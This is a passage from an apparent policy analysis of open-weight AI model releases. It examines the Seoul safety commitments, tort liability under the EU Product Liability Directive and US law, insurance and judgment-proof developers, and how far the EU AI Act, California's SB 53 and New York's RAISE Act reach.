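Alibaba also kept some abilities for its own service. The public weights of Qwen3.8-Max handle only text and lack the hosted version's million-token context window (the amount of text the model can consider at once), according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Alibaba presumably did this to attract paying customers, but it shows that a developer can find it commercially worthwhile to publish a reduced version of its best model. Developers could reduce dangerous abilities in the same way.

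### The promises made in Seoul

A voluntary promise can help a company's reputation by giving outsiders something definite to check. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company would assess severe risks and at what threshold it would consider them intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that threshold.

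Zhipu (Z.ai), one of the original sixteen, released GLM-5.2 more than a year after the deadline. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that the company had published no safety framework for the model and hadn't answered TechCrunch's questions. Zhipu may have had internal rules, but it had promised to publish them. Later in 2026 it wrote its risk management framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI. Whether this fulfils the promise depends on the company setting thresholds in advance and applying them to its own releases.

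Z.ai did change its conduct with GLM-5.3. In late 2025, it often released models within hours of finishing their training, according to Cognitive Revolution's introduction to the interview with Li. In August 2026, it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of extra safety work because it had trained the model to find security flaws and the model had become very good at it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the delay on 14 August and said Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights after release. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

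A two-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company used to releasing models in hours. But Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the tests were finished, and then kept to it. It published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell what result would have made it wait longer or withhold the weights.

Other signatories that publish weights have mixed records. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. The twelve included Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere and OpenAI, which have all released open-weight models. Zhipu, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute, the Emirati developer of the Falcon models, were not on the list. Mistral has since published Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images, so a developer without a published framework may still invest in safeguards. Meta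 published a framework but drew criticism for releasing its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment of them against it.

Whether a developer signed is a poor guide to what it does before a release. OpenAI signed and tested tampered copies of gpt-oss. Thinking Machines, which didn't exist in 2024, ran the same kind of test on Inkling. Casper and colleagues found in their survey that the documentation for GLM-4.5 from Z.ai, a signatory, mentioned none of the five precautions, while Alibaba, which never signed, at least described selecting its training data for safety.

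The promise did give journalists a standard to hold Z.ai to. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot made no such promise in Seoul, so they can release a model without a framework and not break their word. A purely voluntary commitment therefore exposes signatories to more criticism than companies that don't sign, which gives a company with doubts about its own record a reason not to sign.

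## Liability for harm done with released weights

Customers rarely reward safeguards that protect other people, but courts can make a developer pay for the harm its model does. In the two-developer example, a developer would keep its safeguards if it expected to pay more than 15 of the 40 in harm its model caused. These claims mostly fall under tort law, which lets people sue for harm even if they had no contract with whoever caused it. The law professor Gabriel Weil, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, wants liability to focus more on harm to these third parties than on how AI companies serve their own customers.

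### Negligence and strict liability

A developer pays for harm under a negligence rule only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. Kahn (2026) notes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the owner of a tiger is strictly liable in many places for anyone the animal hurts.

Negligence and strict liability both give people a reason to be careful. Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the two rules differ in how much they limit risky activity. Some accidents happen even when taxi drivers drive carefully. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for those accidents, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the expected cost of accidents, and people take a taxi only when the ride is worth the full cost.

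For an open-weight developer, care means safeguards and testing, and the activity is publishing models. Because users can remove built-in safeguards, some harm remains however careful the developer is. Under negligence, a careful developer isn't liable for that harm and can ignore it when deciding whether to publish. Strict liability makes the developer take that harm into account, which matters most for a model that would be too dangerous to publish with any safeguard now available.

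A developer that gives its model away can't raise the price to cover harm done with it, and it collects only a small part of what users gain. If it has to pay for all the harm, it may withhold models that would do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan, writing on foundation models in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, treats such external benefits as significant in deciding whether strict liability should cover misuse.

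American courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs among them because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would make whoever deploys a model liable, so that a company couldn't escape liability by using an open one. That would work for a business that deploys an AI agent on the internet, but it would do little about criminals who can't pay. It would also give developers a reason to publish a risky model instead of deploying it themselves.

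### Which releases the EU directive covers

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, extends strict liability to software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats the software's developer as the manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect.

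The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model's weights for other researchers would normally be exempt. A company isn't exempt just because the download is free, since the directive also covers products given away in the course of a commercial activity. Z.ai and Moonshot publish weights partly to attract customers and investors, which looks commercial. However, under the directive's preamble, posting open-source software on an open repository doesn't normally count as supplying it to the market, so courts will have to decide when posting weights becomes commercial promotion.

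They may also have to decide which models are open-source. The preamble describes software whose source code is openly shared and that anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Many open-weight models may not qualify, because their developers withhold the training code or, like Moonshot, restrict large hosting companies. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) prefer the term "open spectrum AI" because such systems are open to different degrees, which makes an all-or-nothing exemption hard to apply.

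Even where the directive applies, it covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Companies can't claim, so if criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, an injured patient might have a claim but the hospital wouldn't. Financial loss and invasion of privacy don't qualify by themselves, which leaves out much of the harm from fraud and fake sexual images.

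Under the directive, a developer can't use its licence to avoid liability to an injured person, so Moonshot's statement that it provides Kimi K3 "as is" would not defeat such a claim. The directive also forbids EU countries from adopting stricter or laxer rules, with limited exceptions. This largely prevents them from competing for developers by weakening these rules, which removes one route to a Delaware effect within the EU.

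The directive will take time to have much effect. Products already on the market remain under the 1985 directive, which was not written with software in mind. National parliaments also have to pass laws to apply the new directive. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). People in a country that misses the deadline generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company.

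The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want to revive the directive, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough.

### Finding out which model did the harm

When a company runs its own model, victims usually know whom to sue. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, which the court considered part of Google's own business (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a suit against OpenAI over attacks by its agents.

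The EU directive lets courts order a developer to hand over relevant evidence, but a criminal who runs downloaded weights on a private computer leaves no record with the developer. The directive also requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This helps only a victim who has found the right developer, and investigators may recover a malicious program without learning which model wrote it.

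Even a victim who identifies the model may have trouble proving that it made a difference. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, and the developer can use the marginal-risk argument that the criminal would have used another model. If several equally capable models are available, every developer can make this argument, and the victim may recover nothing from any of them.

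American courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women injured by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. Courts have seldom extended the idea to other products. It would also suit AI models poorly, because they differ in their capabilities and safeguards, whereas the drug was essentially the same whoever made it. A careful developer whose models are widely downloaded could have to pay for harm caused by a careless developer's less popular model.

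### Modified models and deliberate misuse

Someone who removes a model's refusals may bear more of the blame than its developer. Under the EU directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the new version. A hobbyist who posts a modified model for free probably isn't acting commercially, so a victim may have no claim against the hobbyist under the directive.

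The original developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after release. A victim could reply that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove. The defence may also fail if the developer authorised the modification, and many open licences expressly allow users to modify the weights. Whether such a general permission counts as authorisation is an open question.

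The directive could also make careful testing a disadvantage. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee it. A developer that tested copies of its model with the refusals removed has foreseen that change. Someone who later removes the refusals might therefore not count as a new manufacturer, which would leave the careful developer as the more obvious defendant. A developer that never considered tampering could more easily argue that someone else had made a different product.

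Courts applying the directive also have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. Under the preamble, this includes some misuse, such as mistakes by children or by a machine operator who isn't concentrating. Asking a model to help build a weapon is predictable, but it isn't that kind of mistake. The directive keeps a manufacturer fully liable when a criminal exploits a defect, such as a security hole, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective.

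If an attacker hijacks someone's AI agent and uses it to delete family photographs, the owner has a fairly strong claim, because people can expect an agent not to obey strangers. Someone injured by a weapon that a model helped someone build has a weaker claim, because a model that answers questions accurately isn't obviously defective. The directive therefore probably adds most to the incentive to build safeguards that customers already want.

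Under American negligence law, liability depends more directly on whether the developer should have foreseen the crime and taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A developer that has published tests of its model's hacking ability would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen someone using the model for hacking. Unless courts also treat careful testing as evidence of reasonable care, developers will have a reason to test less or write less down.

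### Defendants abroad

For products from outside the EU, the directive also makes the importer and the manufacturer's European representative liable. If neither exists, a company that handles the product's storage or delivery in the EU may be liable instead. These rules work well for physical goods, which somebody has to bring into the EU, but someone in Lyon who downloads weights from a Chinese developer may not be dealing with any importer. A repository is liable only in narrow circumstances, such as when it appears to be the supplier and doesn't identify a responsible company in the EU after a victim asks.

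A European company that sells access to the model is easier to sue, and it could demand better safeguards from the developer or add its own. A victim could also win a judgment against the foreign developer and try to collect from its European revenue or property. Developers that sell hosting or other services in Europe therefore have more to lose than those that only publish files.

### American courts and legislatures

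Steep writes in *Unlimited Liability* that American law generally makes an AI company pay only if the victim proves negligence. Most prominent cases concern services that AI companies run themselves. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) gives the example of *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a suit over deepfake images.

An earlier case is closer to open weights because one company allegedly supplied technology for another's product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable for supplying a component. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision. American courts don't seem to have decided whether a developer is liable when a stranger modifies its published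 weights and uses them to hurt someone.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves by saying that it acted autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that they didn't cause it. California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. That bill would have kept the original developer responsible for modified versions unless someone had retrained them with a very large amount of computing power.

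Texas has gone partly in the other direction. Its AI law, also in force since January 2026, protects a company from state penalties if someone else uses its system for a purpose the law prohibits. It also gives some protection, known as a safe harbour, to companies that find violations themselves and follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The safe harbour applies to actions by the state's attorney general, so it doesn't stop victims from bringing ordinary tort claims.

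Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law and would make a deployer that substantially modified the system liable as a developer. A year later, a bipartisan group of senators called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports.

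### Developers that can't pay

A company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should if a court could award more than that. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 has no more reason to fear a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court awards.

In the two-developer example, let the expected harm of 40 be a 4% chance of a disaster that does 1,000 of harm. If the developer has assets of A and victims win with probability q, it expects to pay

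0.04 × q × A

as long as A is no more than 1,000. It keeps its safeguards if this exceeds the 15 it would gain by cutting them.

| Developer's assets | Expected payment if victims always win | Expected payment if they win half the time |
|---|---|---|
| **300** | 12 | 6 |
| **500** | 20 | 10 |
| **1,000** | 40 | 20 |

Liability leads a developer to keep its safeguards only if the developer has at least 375 in assets when victims always win, or 750 when they win half the time. A developer with 300 in assets therefore cuts its safeguards in both cases, while one with 500 cuts them only if victims win half the time.

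Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish a defendant who can't pay from one whom victims never manage to hold responsible. If victims win half the time, courts could in principle double the damages, which would restore a developer's incentive to take care if it is rich enough to pay them but would have no effect on one that is already bankrupt.

Limited assets matter much less for small, frequent harms. If the same expected harm came from a 40% chance of causing 100 in damage, a developer with 300 in assets could pay in full and would expect to lose 40. Liability is therefore weakest against the disasters that cause the most concern about open weights. Google could pay for a much larger disaster than a start-up could, but a large company might publish a model through a subsidiary with few assets.

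Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose safeguards only halve the chance of disaster, from 4% to 2%. Under strict liability, adding them reduces the developer's expected payment by 2% of its assets, so it adds them only if its assets exceed 750. Under negligence, a developer with adequate safeguards owes nothing, so adding them saves it an expected 4% of its assets, and assets of 375 are enough. A clear standard of care can therefore lead a smaller developer to add safeguards when strict liability can't, but it doesn't make that developer take into account the harm its safeguards fail to prevent.

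### What insurers can do

A government could require developers to buy insurance for the full 1,000. If the insurer can tell whether a model has safeguards that prevent the disaster, it will charge about 40 for a model without them and almost nothing for a model with them. Even a developer with assets of 300 would then keep the safeguards. If the insurer can't tell, it has to charge all developers the same, and the developer again gains 15 by cutting safeguards. The developer may be even less careful than before, because the insurer now pays for any disaster. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance can improve or weaken incentives to take care, depending on whether insurers can observe that care.

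An insurer, like a regulator, can download an open-weight model and test its safeguards, but it would have little history from which to estimate the chance of a disaster.

A government could instead allow only developers with enough assets to publish powerful models. This would exclude some small developers that could pay for the expected harm of 40 but don't have 1,000 in assets. Shavell also suggests extending liability to others who have assets and some control over the risk. For open-weight models, these might be large hosting companies or a developer's parent company.

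Private insurers seem to be withdrawing from some AI risks. *The AI Liability Squeeze* (Robinson, 2026) reported that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had added AI exclusions to ordinary business policies from January 2026. The change may be smaller than Robinson suggests, because AIG told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that it had no plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

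Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, has also offered specialist policies since 2025 for claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. But these mainly protect businesses that use AI, and poor performance is easier to price than the chance that a stranger will misuse a model's weights. If insurers exclude misuse, a wealthy developer has more reason to be careful because its own money is at risk, but victims of a developer with few assets would get very little.

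### Would developers stop publishing?

Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a similar argument about proposals in California, New York and other states to hold developers liable for misuse or modification by third parties. Under such rules, an open-weight developer's safest choice may be not to release its weights, because it can't monitor its users or cut them off, and it can't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable care when most existing practice comes from closed models.

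In the example, this could happen if safeguards halve the expected harm to 20 and a developer rich enough to pay all damages could earn 80 by keeping its model closed. If both developers publish with safeguards, each earns 90 before damages. Strict liability reduces this to 70, so the developer keeps its model closed. Under a negligence rule under which those safeguards are clearly adequate, it still earns 90 and publishes. If it cut the safeguards while its rival kept them, it would earn 105 before damages and expect to pay 40, leaving 65.

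Keeping the model closed prevents 20 in harm but costs the developer 10. If users also lose more than 10 by not having the weights, strict liability has made society worse off. The result is even worse if a developer beyond the reach of the courts publishes an equally capable model and every misuser switches to it, because keeping the careful developer's model closed then prevents no harm. Its users have to choose between a closed model and a less careful developer's open one.

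But withholding a model's weights gives defenders time if no comparable open model exists yet, so some deterrence of release is desirable. The objection that liability deters release is strongest for models whose capabilities are already widely available, and there is little direct evidence of how large the effect is. Meta cited new safety concerns, not lawsuits, when it suggested that it might keep its most capable models closed.

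Some legal scholars reject a general exemption for open models. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares such an exemption to a now discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits. Choi argues that giving something valuable to the public is generous, but the giver should still take due care. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open and closed models to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research.

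Open-weight and closed developers can be held to the same standard without having to use the same safeguards. A useful safe harbour for open-weight developers would list steps they can take before release, such as filtering certain hazardous subjects out of the training data, testing copies of the model that someone has tried to tamper with, and getting an outside evaluation. AI Frontiers suggests requiring outside evaluations and a written explanation of the decision to publish, which it says would burden open developers less than uncertain liability. A developer would know it was protected if it met these conditions, and would otherwise have to defend itself in court.

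A safe harbour that requires only paperwork would shield developers from liability without making anyone else safer. One that prescribes a particular method could become outdated within months, and developers would have little reason to do more than it requires. Even a good safe harbour would need to exclude models that remain too dangerous after every available precaution. I think a negligence rule with a regularly updated safe harbour is the better choice for most open-weight releases, because strict liability gives developers too much reason to withhold a model when they can't collect its benefits. Strict liability makes more sense for the few models that would add a serious new danger.

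Neither rule does much about developers that victims can't identify, reach or collect from. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) treats the chance of escaping a lawsuit and the inability to pay as two of the main considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. Both favour rules that apply before release. Liability has the advantage that developers know their own models better than a regulator, which may not know which safeguards are worth their cost. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) criticises people who support liability in order to argue against regulation. That criticism seems right for open weights, because a court can act only after the harm, when the developer may be bankrupt and the weights are still available.

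## How far EU and California rules reach

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 put duties on developers before they release a model. Either law could raise safeguards beyond its territory, because a developer usually publishes one set of weights for the whole world. But a developer can exclude Europeans from its licence, or publish from a country where neither law is easy to enforce.

### What the AI Act asks of open-weight developers

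The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and bind any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading weights to a public repository for download in the EU as placing them on the market. The Product Liability Directive is narrower, since uploading open-source software this way doesn't normally count as placing it on the market.

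According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer has to document how it built and tested its model, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU also has to appoint a representative in the EU. A developer that releases its model as open source doesn't have to document the model, inform those companies or appoint a representative, but it still has to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

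None of these duties requires a safeguard against misuse. The Act demands little from ordinary closed models, so the exemption for their open-source equivalents removes little protection. The exemption does leave the authorities with less information, and with nobody in Europe to contact if the developer is abroad.

The exemption also doesn't cover every model described as open. The licence has to let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The guidelines rule out licences that require a separate agreement above a certain scale of use, which would probably disqualify Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. They allow narrow, proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, so a developer can forbid the use of its model to build weapons and still keep the exemption.

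### When the stricter duties return

The waived duties return, along with heavier ones, if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others that are equally capable. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but if the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

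A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for V3, the model on which it built R1. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is well above it, although R1 was the better model at mathematics and programming. The threshold therefore misses efficient models unless the Commission designates them.

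It also doesn't cover most people who remove safeguards. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data, used about 0.05% as much text as the original training. Anyone who removes a model's refusals and posts the result will stay far below the compute threshold.

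Developers can show that they meet the systemic-risk duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, developers should use safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and further training, taking into account how they distribute the model, but each developer defines how much risk is acceptable. Özcan and colleagues point out that because developers can hardly monitor published weights, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

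The code's standard for protecting model weights from theft gets weaker as open models improve, because a developer doesn't have to meet it if people can already download a more capable model. The abandoned American export rule had the same weakness.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gave developers a year to prepare before its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The office can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models released before August 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

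The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). That is a serious threat for a closed model, but for an open-weight model the Commission could stop only official downloads and European hosting.

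By late November, reported enforcement had not gone beyond asking questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, and that The Future Society and other groups had urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, removals from the market and fines. These groups also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, including how much compute they used. Nobody can determine that figure with certainty from published weights, although anyone can use the weights to test for refusals.

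The office is also small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National governments, which enforce other parts of the Act, were behind schedule too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of the pace and the resources.

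In October the Commission's procedural rules for fines were still a draft. The draft would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Long deadlines help a small office, but a leading open-weight model may be obsolete within months. A fine imposed years later can influence a release only if the developer expects it and has European revenue to lose.

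### California's and New York's laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both mainly require transparency from large developers, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about serious incidents.

| | EU systemic-risk rules | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
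|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| **Developer's yearly revenue** | Any | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million |
| **Incident reports** | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

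Neither the EU nor California exempts open-weight models, but their thresholds leave out many developers who publish them. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with less than half the computing needed to fall under California's law. Z.ai's 2024 revenue was roughly $45 million, less than a tenth of the level at which that law's main duties begin. The fines are also small relative to a large developer's revenue. One with €2 billion in turnover could owe up to €60 million under the EU's rules and up to $1 million per violation in California.

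SB 53 handles one weakness of the marginal-risk argument well. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in much the same form outside general-purpose AI models. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answers by pointing to a rival's model, which keeps the baseline from rising with every release.

California's SB 53 helped New York to adopt a similar law but probably made that law weaker. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to a rewrite that followed SB 53 and dropped the ban. Developers that already had to follow SB 53 had good reason to prefer a second law like it, just as carmakers preferred to meet one set of exhaust limits.

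### Whether federal law overrides the states

So far, Congress has not overridden these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to preempt state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). According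 to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), the Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

A federal override of state AI laws could strengthen safeguards or weaken them. The Senate's version would add a protection that the states don't offer, since SB 53 doesn't let California stop a release. A law that only suspended state rules for three years would remove the disclosure they require. California can't prevent either outcome, because Congress can displace the state's AI law as it displaced the state's rules on cars.

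### Bradford's conditions and a free download

Under Bradford's theory, the EU's rules should spread if its market is large, its regulators are capable, its rules are strict, the targets of those rules can't move away, and companies can't cheaply make a separate version for Europe. Open weights meet these conditions only partly.

The European market is large, and its demand for open-weight models is growing. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software and that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it switched to DeepSeek-V3. Ofonagoro's *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that EU agencies are also testing Chinese models on secure infrastructure.

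But a large market gives a regulator leverage only to the extent that the regulator can cut off revenue from it. In the two-developer example, a developer gains 15 by leaving out safeguards. If it earns 20 from Europe and the EU can cut off all of that, the developer will add the safeguards. If it would keep half, perhaps because American hosts still serve European customers, it loses only 10 and leaves the safeguards out.

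Thirty-six regulatory staff can't monitor every release. But even a small team could regularly publish test results on refusals and hijacking, because it doesn't need the developer's permission to test published weights.

The EU's rules are stricter than American federal law, but they mostly concern process. They require developers to assess, test, reduce and report risks, without setting a minimum level of tamper resistance for the weights. Two developers could both comply and still publish models with very different safeguards. Vogel's mechanism is weaker for rules of this kind.

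Some of the people a rule is meant to affect can move more easily than others. European companies stay in Europe, so a developer that wants their business has to deal with European law. People who misuse models are much less tied to one place. Someone in Brazil could attack a hospital in Lyon with a model that no European company has ever used.

How easily a developer can make a separate version of a model for one market depends on the safeguard. A developer trains refusals late in the process, so it could cheaply publish one version for Europe and another for everyone else. To filter the pretraining data only for Europe, it would have to train the model twice. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, called this second kind of split "early forking" and expected its cost to lead some companies to offer the compliant version everywhere.

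Suppose a second pretraining run costs $50 million, a second round of refusal training costs $500,000, and a restricted model would lose the developer $2 million of business outside Europe. If the EU required refusals, the developer would publish a second version with fewer refusals, which people in Europe could download as easily as anyone else. If the EU required filtered pretraining data, the developer would publish only the filtered version. A filtering rule would thus be more likely to improve weights worldwide, and the safeguard would also be harder to remove, but the Act doesn't specifically require filtering.

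### Signing, leaving and complying

Developers can divide the market most easily by excluding some places in a model's licence. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it denied people living in the EU and companies based there the rights to the versions that process images. It did the same with Llama 4 in April 2025. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

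Meta's exclusion is ambiguous evidence about the AI Act. When the company announced in July 2024 that it would hold back its image models, it blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, and its main dispute was over using Europeans' posts as training data. Still, the licences show that a developer can respond to strict rules by leaving. Leaving also did little to protect third parties, because it stopped European businesses from using the models lawfully without adding any safeguard to the weights. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such licence terms are easy to enforce, citing reports of Chinese military use of Llama models even though Meta's licence forbids it.

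The Commission's guidelines partly address developers leaving the EU market. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and the exclusion also covers products containing its model, a company that builds such a product and sells it there takes over the developer's duties. That company didn't train the model and may know little about how it was tested. Meta's licences expressly let Europeans use products that contain the excluded models, so Meta may remain responsible when an American company sells one in Europe.

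Other developers have chosen to cooperate. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere, all of which have published model weights. xAI, which has released the weights of older Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, which matters most for misuse.

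Meta refused to sign, saying the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories, and the Commission's list still doesn't include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. The developers of the strongest open-weight models are therefore mostly outside the code. They must still obey the Act and convince the Commission by other means that they do.

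Chinese developers have also stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu suggests that signing could help them sell in Europe but might lead Beijing to restrict the export of their best weights, while staying out makes compliance more expensive and leaves them without a say in the rules.

No major open-weight developer seems to have announced that it changed its weights worldwide to comply with the Act. Some may have done so without saying so, since a company that tests a model more thoroughly for European regulators releases the same weights everywhere. But OpenAI already had its own safety framework when it tested tampered copies of gpt-oss, and Z.ai didn't cite European law when it delayed GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. So far, the Act's effect on paperwork is better documented, and a company can publish the same documents worldwide at no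 extra cost.

### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted a Brussels effect for parts of the EU's AI rules two years before the Act became law. They expected multinational companies to offer some compliant products outside Europe and other governments to copy some of the rules.

They were most confident about what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. That prediction remains largely untested because the EU has postponed the rules. The rules for certain high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The delay counts against the forecast, which assumed that the EU would regulate strictly and quickly.

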